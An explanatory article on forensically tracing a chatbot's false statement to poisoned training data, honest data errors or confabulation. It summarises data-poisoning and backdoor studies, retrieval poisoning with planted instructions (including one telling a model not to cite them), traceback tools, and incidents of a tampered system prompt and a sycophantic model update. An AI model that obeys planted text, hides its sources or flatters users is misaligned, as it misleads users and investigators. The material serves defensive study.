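# Tracing a language model's false statement to poisoned data, honest data errors or confabulation

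## Three causes of a false statement and the traces each leaves

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues, and some of that text is false. Most users only need to know that a statement is wrong, but a developer, a regulator or a person harmed by the statement may also need to know where it came from. A mistake in one document calls for a different remedy from an attack on the training data, and neither remedy helps if the model made the claim up. Tracing a false statement means telling these three origins apart, using machine learning, computer security and research into who wrote a document and when.

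Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether a patient can take velorin with tasocept (both names are invented). The chatbot falsely answers that the combination causes liver failure.

The pharmacist would see the same words on the screen whether the cause was poisoned data, an honest data error or confabulation. In the first case, a competitor of velorin's maker might have put up forty web pages warning of liver failure, which a developer's crawler copied into the model's training text. In the second, a library might have scanned an old drug handbook with software that ran two columns together, putting a warning about another drug in the entry for velorin. In the third, no text would link the two drugs to liver failure. The model could have processed a handful of sentences about velorin and many thousands in which one drug plus another damages the liver, then produced a sentence that followed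 the same pattern.

### How training stores a fact

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts so as to make the training text more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training pushes up is

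log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, does this on up to trillions of words of general text. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller, selected set of examples. The formula has no term for truth, so if a page contains the sentence about velorin and liver failure, a training step on that page makes "liver" a little more probable after "velorin with tasocept causes", whether the author was right, mistaken or lying.

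The change goes into weights that the model also uses for many other sentences. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) notes that recent work locates much factual knowledge in a model's MLP layers, blocks of weights that transform the internal representation of each token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a small model in which the representation of a subject is a sum of overlapping codes, one for each of its attributes, and the MLP selects the attribute the question asks about. This kind of storage has no separate entry for velorin that an investigator could inspect, and no record of which page supplied it.

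Asking a chatbot for its source gives weak evidence because the reply is another prediction. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe ordinary models as "oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge. Using a synthetic corpus of invented biographies, they attached an identifier to every document and trained a model to cite it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the method to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. They also collected earlier measurements of references that models gave from memory, with hallucination rates of 86% in one study and up to 91.4% in another. Those figures date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better, but a model without this training still has no record in which to look up its sources.

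### Poisoned data, benign data errors and confabulation

Poisoned data is training data that someone placed or altered to change what the model does. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset, in which replacing just 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Some poisoned data creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or topic, called the trigger.

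A benign data error is a falsehood that entered the training data by honest mistake. The best-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. When the papers were later scanned, software joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. Decades after the papers were published, the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers judged, from what they knew of each model's training data, that the phrase most likely entered through Common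 Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

A confabulation is a false statement that the model makes up, without any training text that states it. Cleaning the data does not eliminate confabulations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates for one person's birthday in three attempts, despite being told to answer only if it knew.

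These definitions are based on cause, and the research literature does not always use the words this way. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite, confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would limit it to output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input, so a false answer that the data supports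 does not count. Their example is a model whose data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. The Tokyo text was correct when written and later went out of date, but an investigator would trace it in the same way as a benign data error.

Real cases can also mix the causes, since the text a model trained on may contain both the true claim and the false one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of the same facts, in varying proportions. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false version in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed roughly between 25% and 35% throughout, so the false version mostly replaced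 the true one rather than just making the models less decided. The added training text contained only these claims, so the percentages of false statements are shares of the text about a fact, not of all the text a model trained on. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which suggests that obscure topics are not the only ones at risk.

A model can also garble a true text. For example, the corpus might contain a correct warning about velorin and a third drug, and the model might replace the third drug with tasocept. This is a confabulation by the definition above, since no text asserts the false claim, yet the true warning may have contributed a good deal to it. The HALoGEN benchmark classes such misremembering as a separate type of error. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey that groups causes by data, training and the moment of generation,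 also allows causes to overlap, since gaps in the data can combine with an unstable way of picking tokens.

### Causation and intent

Because of such mixtures, "the training data caused it" needs a precise meaning. The useful meaning is that the model would not have made the statement, or would have made it less often, if the suspect text had been missing and the training otherwise the same. Evidence for this comes from the model and its data. Whether someone put the text there on purpose is a separate question, and because the weights do not record intent, evidence about it has to come from authors, accounts, dates and edit histories.

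An investigator may be able to tell whether a falsehood was planted deliberately but not whether it reached the model through training, or the reverse. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented to test chatbots. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real by April 2024. The falsehood was undoubtedly deliberate, since the researchers have explained their intent and one preprint stated that the condition was made up. It is less clear how the falsehood reached the chatbots. A few months is a short time for new text to reach users through training, and a chatbot that searches the web could have found the posts directly.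 With "vegetative electron microscopy", investigators had good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but only the history of the scans and the Farsi dot shows that it began as an accident.

A hoax about velorin that its author wrote to frighten patients, without thinking of language models, is neither an honest error nor poisoned data as defined here. To distinguish such a hoax from poisoned data, an investigator would have to learn whom the author meant to mislead.

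### What each cause predicts

| What to examine | Confabulation | Benign data error | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to repeated and reworded questions | Often vary: liver failure once, a rash the next time | Usually repeat the same claim | Usually repeat the same claim, provided any trigger is present |
| The claim in the corpus | Absent, though similar true texts may exist | Present | Usually present, perhaps only in the fine-tuning data |
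| Dependence on a trigger | None expected | None expected | Present if the poison created a backdoor |
| Pattern of sources | None assert the claim | Copies that lead back to a slip, such as a bad scan | Often a cluster with a common author, wording or date |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. Stability is the easiest trace to check and to overrate. The persistent errors that Kim and colleagues describe can arise because the training data lacked the fact or because the model learned it too weakly. A model may therefore be wrong under every wording of a question even though its training data never contained the falsehood. The investigator should check whether the model gives the same wrong claim each time or different ones. Even a repeated claim can be a default guess. For example, a model may keep naming liver failure because it is the most probable ending for sentences about drug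 interactions.

The stability of a false statement also doesn't show whether it came from poisoned data or an honest error, because the model learns both in the same way. Only a trigger or the pattern of sources can distinguish them, and many attacks use no trigger. An honest error can also be copied dozens of times and look like a poisoning campaign.

Poisoned data can teach a model a general habit, so searching the corpus for the exact sentence a later patient received might find nothing. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that recommended harmful drug combinations. The resulting model recommended such combinations for 60.2% of test patients, against 0.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers, and the behaviour carried over to patient summaries from a different collection. Standard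 tests did little to reveal the poisoning. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 80.8% for the clean model and 80.2% for the poisoned one, although on another benchmark, PubMedQA, it fell from 67.7% to 61.2%. In the same study, a malicious prompt given to an unaltered GPT-4o produced harmful combinations in 61.2% of cases, nearly the same rate as poisoned training, so the output alone could not have shown whether the prompt or the training was responsible.

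### Three levels of access

Which of these predictions an investigator can check depends on what the model's owner hands over.

- With questions only, an investigator can repeat and reword the question, try suspected triggers and compare older with newer models, as Snoswell and colleagues did. If the service returns token probabilities, some forms of membership inference become possible: judging from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data.
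- With the weights, the investigator can compute the probability of any sentence exactly, which strengthens membership inference, and can inspect the model's internal activity and scan it for backdoors.
- With the weights, the training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights that the developer saved during training), the investigator can also search the corpus for the claim, rank training examples by their influence on the statement, trace a behaviour to items in the fine-tuning set, and train again without the suspect data.

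Security researchers distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define these terms differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits white-box access to weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data in a separate class, "outside-the-box". An offer of white-box access may therefore exclude the training data that a corpus search needs. If a developer has published its training data, however, anyone can search it without access to the weights.

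Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and prompts but no weights, and reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator can show that the behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say their scheme is untested on real investigations, but limited access to evidence is a familiar problem. Training data is often the most telling evidence about poisoning and the hardest to obtain, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive it. Questioning the model is a poor substitute where a backdoor is possible, because sampling covers only a small fraction of the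 possible inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors.

### Error rates and base rates

Every test makes mistakes, and two numbers describe them. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Neither number gives the probability that a flagged case is real. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything tested:

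P(real | flagged) = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates and b is the base rate.

Suppose poisoned data caused 10 of 1,000 false statements, and a test for poisoning has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test would flag 9 of those 10 statements and about 50 of the other 990, so a flagged statement would have only about a 15% chance of having come from poisoned data. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that chance to 90%. Stronger grounds for suspicion before testing would also raise it. If poisoned data had caused 300 of the 1,000 statements, a flag from the original test would be correct about 89% of the time.

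An investigator seldom knows the base rate of each cause and has to justify an estimate. Farquhar and colleagues built a detector for arbitrary answers and took its success as a sign that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in the models they tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider from the outset that a model may have worked as designed and produced a harmful output without an attack. A published false-positive rate also needs scrutiny because it depends on which innocent cases the researchers tested. If they tested only confabulations, the rate may be far too low for benign data errors, which resemble poisoned data much more closely.

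## Record the incident and rule out sources outside the model

A chatbot's answer depends on its weights and on everything the software gives the model to read before it answers. That input includes the user's question, the earlier conversation and the system prompt (instructions from the operator that users usually cannot see). Often the software also retrieves web pages or other documents for the model to read, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the pharmacist's chatbot had just opened a page warning that velorin and tasocept cause liver failure, training may have played no part in the false statement. Checking for this takes far less effort than any work on training data, but it requires records that may last only days.

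### What to preserve

An investigator should try to save:

- the exact prompt, with the whole conversation and any stored notes from earlier chats, since a small change of wording can change the answer
- the system prompt in force at the time
- the time of the answer and the model's version, preferably a dated identifier and not only the product name
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens) and the random seed
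- the search query and the full text of every retrieved page, as the model received it
- the output of any other tool, such as a drug-interaction database
- the provider's logs, which show the order of events and whether a search ran at all.

An investigator can easily overlook whether the chatbot ran a search. Chatbots are inconsistent about when they use their search tools, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the Web. So why don't they?* A chatbot given the same question may therefore retrieve the hoax page for one user and answer from its weights alone for another.

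The record should include a copy of any retrieved page, not just a link, because the page's owner can edit or delete it. The pharmacist can save the conversation, but usually only the provider has the system prompt and the logs. Providers may delete logs on a schedule, so the first step should be to ask the provider to keep them.

### Updates under an unchanged name

Providers also update models without changing the name that users see. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT, found that it flattered users too much, and began withdrawing it three days later. The name stayed the same throughout, and a month later users could no longer query that version through ChatGPT.

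Suppose the pharmacist's complaint reaches an investigator after six weeks, and the chatbot now answers correctly. The first answer may have been a chance result of random sampling. The provider may have replaced the model or edited the system prompt, or the search engine may have stopped returning the hoax page. Without a record of the original set-up, the investigator can't tell which. If the chatbot still answers wrongly after an update, that is weaker evidence about the cause of the original error, since the new model may be wrong for a different reason.

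Developers who use a model through an API can often request a dated version, but providers eventually retire those versions. Models with downloadable weights are much easier to preserve, because anyone can keep a copy and run it years later.

### Rerunning with one thing changed

The investigator first repeats the original set-up, say 20 times, to learn how often the false statement appears, then changes one part of the input and counts again. Turning search off is the quickest change. If 18 of the 20 original runs mention liver failure and only one of 20 does without search, the retrieved material probably caused most of the false answers. If the count stays at 18, the model can produce the claim without the retrieved pages, and the cause lies in the rest of the input or in the weights. A count of nine would suggest that the retrieved pages contribute but are not the only cause. For models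 that reveal token probabilities, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer test, computing the probability of the same answer with no retrieved text. A high probability means that the model's own knowledge contributed.

Replacing only the suspect passage, with search left on, is a better control than turning search off. The replacement could be a similar warning about kidney damage. If the answer then changes to kidney damage, the model was following the passage. Turning search off can mislead because it may also change the model's instructions, and a model with nothing to read may decline to answer.

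Retrieved text can lead a model to give absurd answers. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, included advice to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a joke Reddit comment in the text supplied to the model.

The investigator also tests the system prompt by restoring the version from before the trouble began, keeping the model fixed and asking again. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began replying to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its system prompts. Outsiders had only xAI's word for the cause, but the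 sudden start and irrelevance of the remarks fit it well. An investigator who started with the training data would have found plenty of text about the same claim and could easily have blamed that text.

xAI used reruns after a second incident, in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. It ran ablations, meaning tests with parts of the instructions removed, and traced the behaviour to a few lines. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

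### Finding the responsible text

A chatbot may have read 50 passages before it answered, and turning search off does not show which of them mattered. Traceback methods give each passage a score. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage and measures how far the probability of the answer falls:

sᵢ = p(answer | all passages) − p(answer | all passages except i).

Removing one passage at a time works if only one page warns of liver failure. If three pages do, removing any one has almost no effect because the other two still support the answer, so all three score close to zero. Giving the model each passage alone solves that problem but fails when the answer needs two passages together. For example, the model might make the claim only when it has both a page stating that velorin belongs to a certain drug family and another stating that the whole family damages the liver when a patient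 also takes tasocept.

Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide credit among players, handle both situations. The software adds the passages one at a time in a random order, records how much each raises the probability of the answer, and averages each passage's effect over many orders. The drawback is that the number of runs grows with the number of passages.

TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups. To find the five most responsible of 200 passages, it would start with eight groups of 25, score each group, keep the five with the highest scores and split those in half. It reaches single passages after about six rounds. When calculating Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions, because a passage that matters only alongside another appears to contribute little in many of the random orders. The final score is the highest of the leave-one-out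 score, the score for each passage alone and this modified Shapley value.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents averaging more than 10,000 words, each with an instruction to give a wrong answer hidden at five random places. On one set of documents, 94% of the passages TracLLM identified contained planted text, and it found 77% of all such passages. The figures for leave-one-out were 17% and 13%. A plain Shapley calculation was about as accurate as TracLLM but took 1,876 seconds per answer, compared with 404 for TracLLM. In a second test, the researchers planted five false texts in a database of 2.7 million, from which the system retrieved 50 for each question. TracLLM scored 89% on both measures.

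TracLLM always returns as many passages as the investigator requests. When the database held only one planted text per question and TracLLM returned five passages, the planted text was among them 92% of the time, but at least four of the five were not planted. Being listed is therefore weak evidence that a passage was planted, and the investigator still has to remove the listed passages and ask the question again. When the researchers did this with three planted texts, the share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% they measured without an attack.

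Asking the model which passages it used is quicker but easier to defeat. GPT-4o identified 88% of the planted texts in the database test, but only 50% when the texts included an instruction not to cite them.

### Tracing through the whole database

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which also looks for planted texts that the attacked system would retrieve only after someone removed the first ones. (Papers in this field call such texts "poisoned", although they never enter the training data.) RAGForensics retrieves the five texts closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one was written to induce the reported answer, whether or not that answer is right. It sets aside the texts that were, retrieves again, and stops when it has found five that were not. Across three attacks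 and three datasets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, with false-positive rates of at most 2.7%.

That false-positive rate is weak evidence of how RAGForensics handles honest mistakes, because the unpoisoned texts in the experiments were ordinary database entries, and most of them didn't support the attacker's answer. A badly scanned drug handbook would support the false answer just as well as a hoax. RAGForensics would probably flag both, and an investigator could distinguish them only by checking their history.

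Zhang and colleagues finally remove the flagged texts and ask the system the question again. If it gives the same false answer, they conclude that an attack on the database did not cause it. That conclusion holds only if the first pass found every planted text.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, showed that RAGForensics may miss poisoned text. It tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On one dataset, the attacks still worked in 68% to 93% of cases after RAGForensics had removed what it flagged, so the re-asking test would have wrongly cleared the database in most cases. RAGForensics still did well against attacks that insert a specific false answer, which matter more here.

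The replacement, RAGOrigin, ranks the database by similarity to the question and feeds the model one batch of five texts at a time. It stops once half of the batches have failed to reproduce the false answer. If all the planted texts are in the first batch, it can stop after ten texts. It then scores each text on three measures: its similarity to the question, how predictable it makes the question, and how probable it makes the false answer. A clustering algorithm divides the averaged scores into a high group and a low group, and RAGOrigin labels the texts in the high group as planted. Over nine attacks and five datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of innocent texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. Each case took around two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

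One of the two groups always scores higher, however, so RAGOrigin would probably flag some texts as poisoned even if nobody had attacked the database. *Who Taught the Lie?* treats checking for an attack as a separate step, and an investigator should do that first.

Even so, these error rates are far lower than investigators should expect when tracing a statement to training data, even if they only need to search the fine-tuning examples. Retrieved text is still available word for word, and the retriever has already narrowed millions of documents to a few dozen. Most importantly, an investigator can delete a retrieved passage and see within seconds what the same model does without it. Deleting a page from the training data doesn't change a finished model, so finding out how the model would have behaved without that page may require retraining it.

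### The case of bixonimania

The case of bixonimania, an invented eye condition, shows how much an investigation depends on records from the first few weeks. Almira Osmanovic Thunström made the condition up to show students how information travels into a language model. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she had aimed at Common Crawl, which many developers train on. A blog post on how many people suffered from bixonimania appeared on Medium on 16 March 2024. A first preprint (a paper posted without peer review) followed on 26 April, and a second, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 6 May.

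She left plenty of warnings in the preprints. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university and its city do not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. She expected some filter to catch the preprints and thought even the blogs had too few mentions to register. However, she noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked them up.

Nature published an account of the experiment on 7 April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's report on that account, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some answers responded to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

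People also took bixonimania for a real condition. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the problem. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's report and almost two years after posting it.

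The second preprint appeared too late to have caused any answer in April 2024, and the first could have affected only those from the last few days of the month. If the earlier answers drew on any source, it must have been the blogs. For the blogs to have reached a model through training, Common Crawl would have had to collect them, and a developer would have had to process that crawl, train on it and release the model, all within about six weeks. Web search needs only an indexed page, so it is a much more likely route for the April answers. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet.

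Confabulation could explain some of these answers. A model asked about "bixonimania" might call it a rare condition, as Copilot did, even if it had never encountered the word. Confabulation is a poor explanation when a chatbot supplied the name in reply to a question that mentioned only eyelids and blue light, because a model is unlikely to invent the same word by chance.

Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports whether search ran for any particular answer, which pages it returned or which model version replied. Asking the same question with search off in April 2024 would have largely settled whether the false answers came from search or training data. By 2025 they could have come from either, because newer models could have trained on the blogs, the preprints and the Cureus paper. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after Nature's report, but this doesn't show where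 the false ones came from, because developers may have changed something or the chatbots may have found the news coverage.

Part of the test is still possible with downloadable models, because their weights have not changed. If one that finished training after the spring of 2024 produces the name bixonimania when given only the symptoms and no web access, the hoax must have reached its training data. That result would not show how Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT came to repeat the hoax in April 2024.

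## Test whether the model has learned the falsehood or is guessing

If the chatbot still says that velorin and tasocept cause liver failure with search off and nothing suspicious in its input, the statement comes from the weights. Either training taught the model that claim, or the model is filling a gap with a plausible answer. An investigator can learn a good deal about which it is by asking more questions, and can learn even more with access to the weights. To interpret the results correctly, the investigator needs some idea of why models guess.

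### Why models guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often. Future text will contain facts that the training data missed, so a calibrated model has to assign some probability to new statements. Nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, because the data doesn't show which new statements are true and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.

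A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how large the reserve must be: the share of future observations that will be new is close to the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. This gives a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300·F/H − 7/√n.

Here s is the singleton rate (the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents, n), m is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The formula's last two terms are usually tiny. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors.

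The bound does not imply that a model will be wrong about facts that appear many times, or about facts that follow a rule, such as sums. It also applies only to calibrated models, and the training that turns a base model (one that has only been pretrained) into a chatbot often reduces calibration.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With N training examples and at least E possible wrong answers to each question, the bound becomes

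error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ again measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If a fifth of a billion training examples each gave a birthday found nowhere else, a calibrated model would give a wrong date at least about 19% of the time.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring rewards guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with t stated in the question. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

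Experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-pair models on film facts and controlled how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, on invented biographies. Current models probably also hallucinate more as this share rises, but the size of the increase may differ. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model assigns probability to statements outside its training data.

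A model can invent an answer even when it knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one of them out. On 2,925 such questions, GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequent associations that override the detail in the question. A model could likewise have learned that velorin is harmless to the liver and still answer "liver failure", because so many texts about drug combinations end that way.

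### How to question the model

The investigator should keep search off, start a new conversation each time, and use the sampling settings saved from the incident.

1. Ask the original question at least ten times.
2. Reword it, for example "Can a patient on tasocept start taking velorin?"
3. Ask it in other languages.
4. Ask the reverse question: "Which drug causes liver failure when taken with tasocept?"
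5. Remove any leading premise. "Why does velorin with tasocept cause liver failure?" should become "What happens if a patient takes velorin with tasocept?"
6. If the service reveals token probabilities, compare the true and false endings of the same sentence.

The reverse question mentions only tasocept and liver failure. If the model names velorin in reply, it has almost certainly learned a link between them, as with the chatbots that supplied the name "bixonimania" from symptoms alone. Failure to name velorin means little, because models often cannot reverse a statement they learned in one direction, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

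Leading premises matter because some prompts have no true continuation, such as Kalai and Vempala's example, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". The names a model gives in response are not evidence of what was in its training data. If the model stops making the liver claim when the premise is removed, the claim probably came from the question.

Repetition, rewording and translation test whether the claim is stable, but a default guess can be stable too. As a control, the investigator asks the same questions about twenty other pairs of invented drug names that resemble "velorin" and "tasocept". Suppose the model predicts liver failure for the original pair in 60% of answers. If it also does so for 55% of the invented pairs, the answer is mostly a default guess. If the figure is only 5%, the model has learned something specific about velorin, tasocept or both. Replacing one name at a time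 would show which.

Comparing probabilities takes care because a longer phrase nearly always has a lower probability than a shorter one, and the same answer can be phrased in many ways. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens in each phrase reduces the effect of length. To handle different phrasings, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and counts the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With three phrasings of "no known interaction" and four of "liver failure", there are twelve pairs. If the true version scores higher in only three, the measure is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the falsehood.

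### Measuring the spread of answers

Ten answers can differ in wording and still agree. "It can cause liver failure" and "The liver may stop working" make the same claim. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues developed, counts meanings instead of words. A language model first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

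SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c and the unit is the nat. A version for services that hide token probabilities uses each group's share of the answers as P(c), and performs about as well.

If nine of ten answers predict liver failure and one predicts a rash, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33 nats. If four answers predict liver failure, three a rash, two kidney damage and one no effect, the entropy is about 1.28 nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

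Ten answers are a small sample. If a model predicts liver failure 70% of the time, about one in seven samples of ten will contain nine or ten answers that predict it. The software can also group the answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain. An investigator with a single disputed statement can check the groups by hand.

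Researchers usually report performance as AUROC, here the chance that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Newer results vary widely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.75 to 0.88 on trivia for small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, but only 0.65 to 0.77 on medical questions. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. Other detectors are not clearly more reliable. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), which covers 17 methods, ten models and eight datasets, leading methods had median scores of around 0.65.

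These scores measure how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, but the investigator already knows that the answer is wrong and needs to determine whether the model confabulated it or learned it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is unsuited to consistent errors learned from training data. So high entropy is evidence of confabulation, but a published AUROC can't be turned into the probability that a particular falsehood came from the data.

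### Evidence inside the model

An investigator who has the model's weights can also check whether the model recognises the subject of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many signals, called features, with only a few active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others on unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player's name.

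Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made it decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One explanation is that chat models decline to answer by default, and recognising a name switches that default off. If so, a model would be most likely to confabulate about a name it recognises but knows little about.

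For velorin, an active unknown-entity feature would favour confabulation. An active known-entity feature would show only that the name was common enough in the training data for the model to recognise it, perhaps from accurate texts that never mention tasocept. Recognition would be more informative for a subject such as bixonimania. Because that name was invented for the hoax, recognising it would suggest that the hoax had reached the training data. The known and unknown labels are imperfect, though, since a model can guess two facts about a player who is absent from its training data.

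No feature is known to mark confabulation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model had a group of features tied to the polite language of refusals, but no feature that marked a made-up answer.

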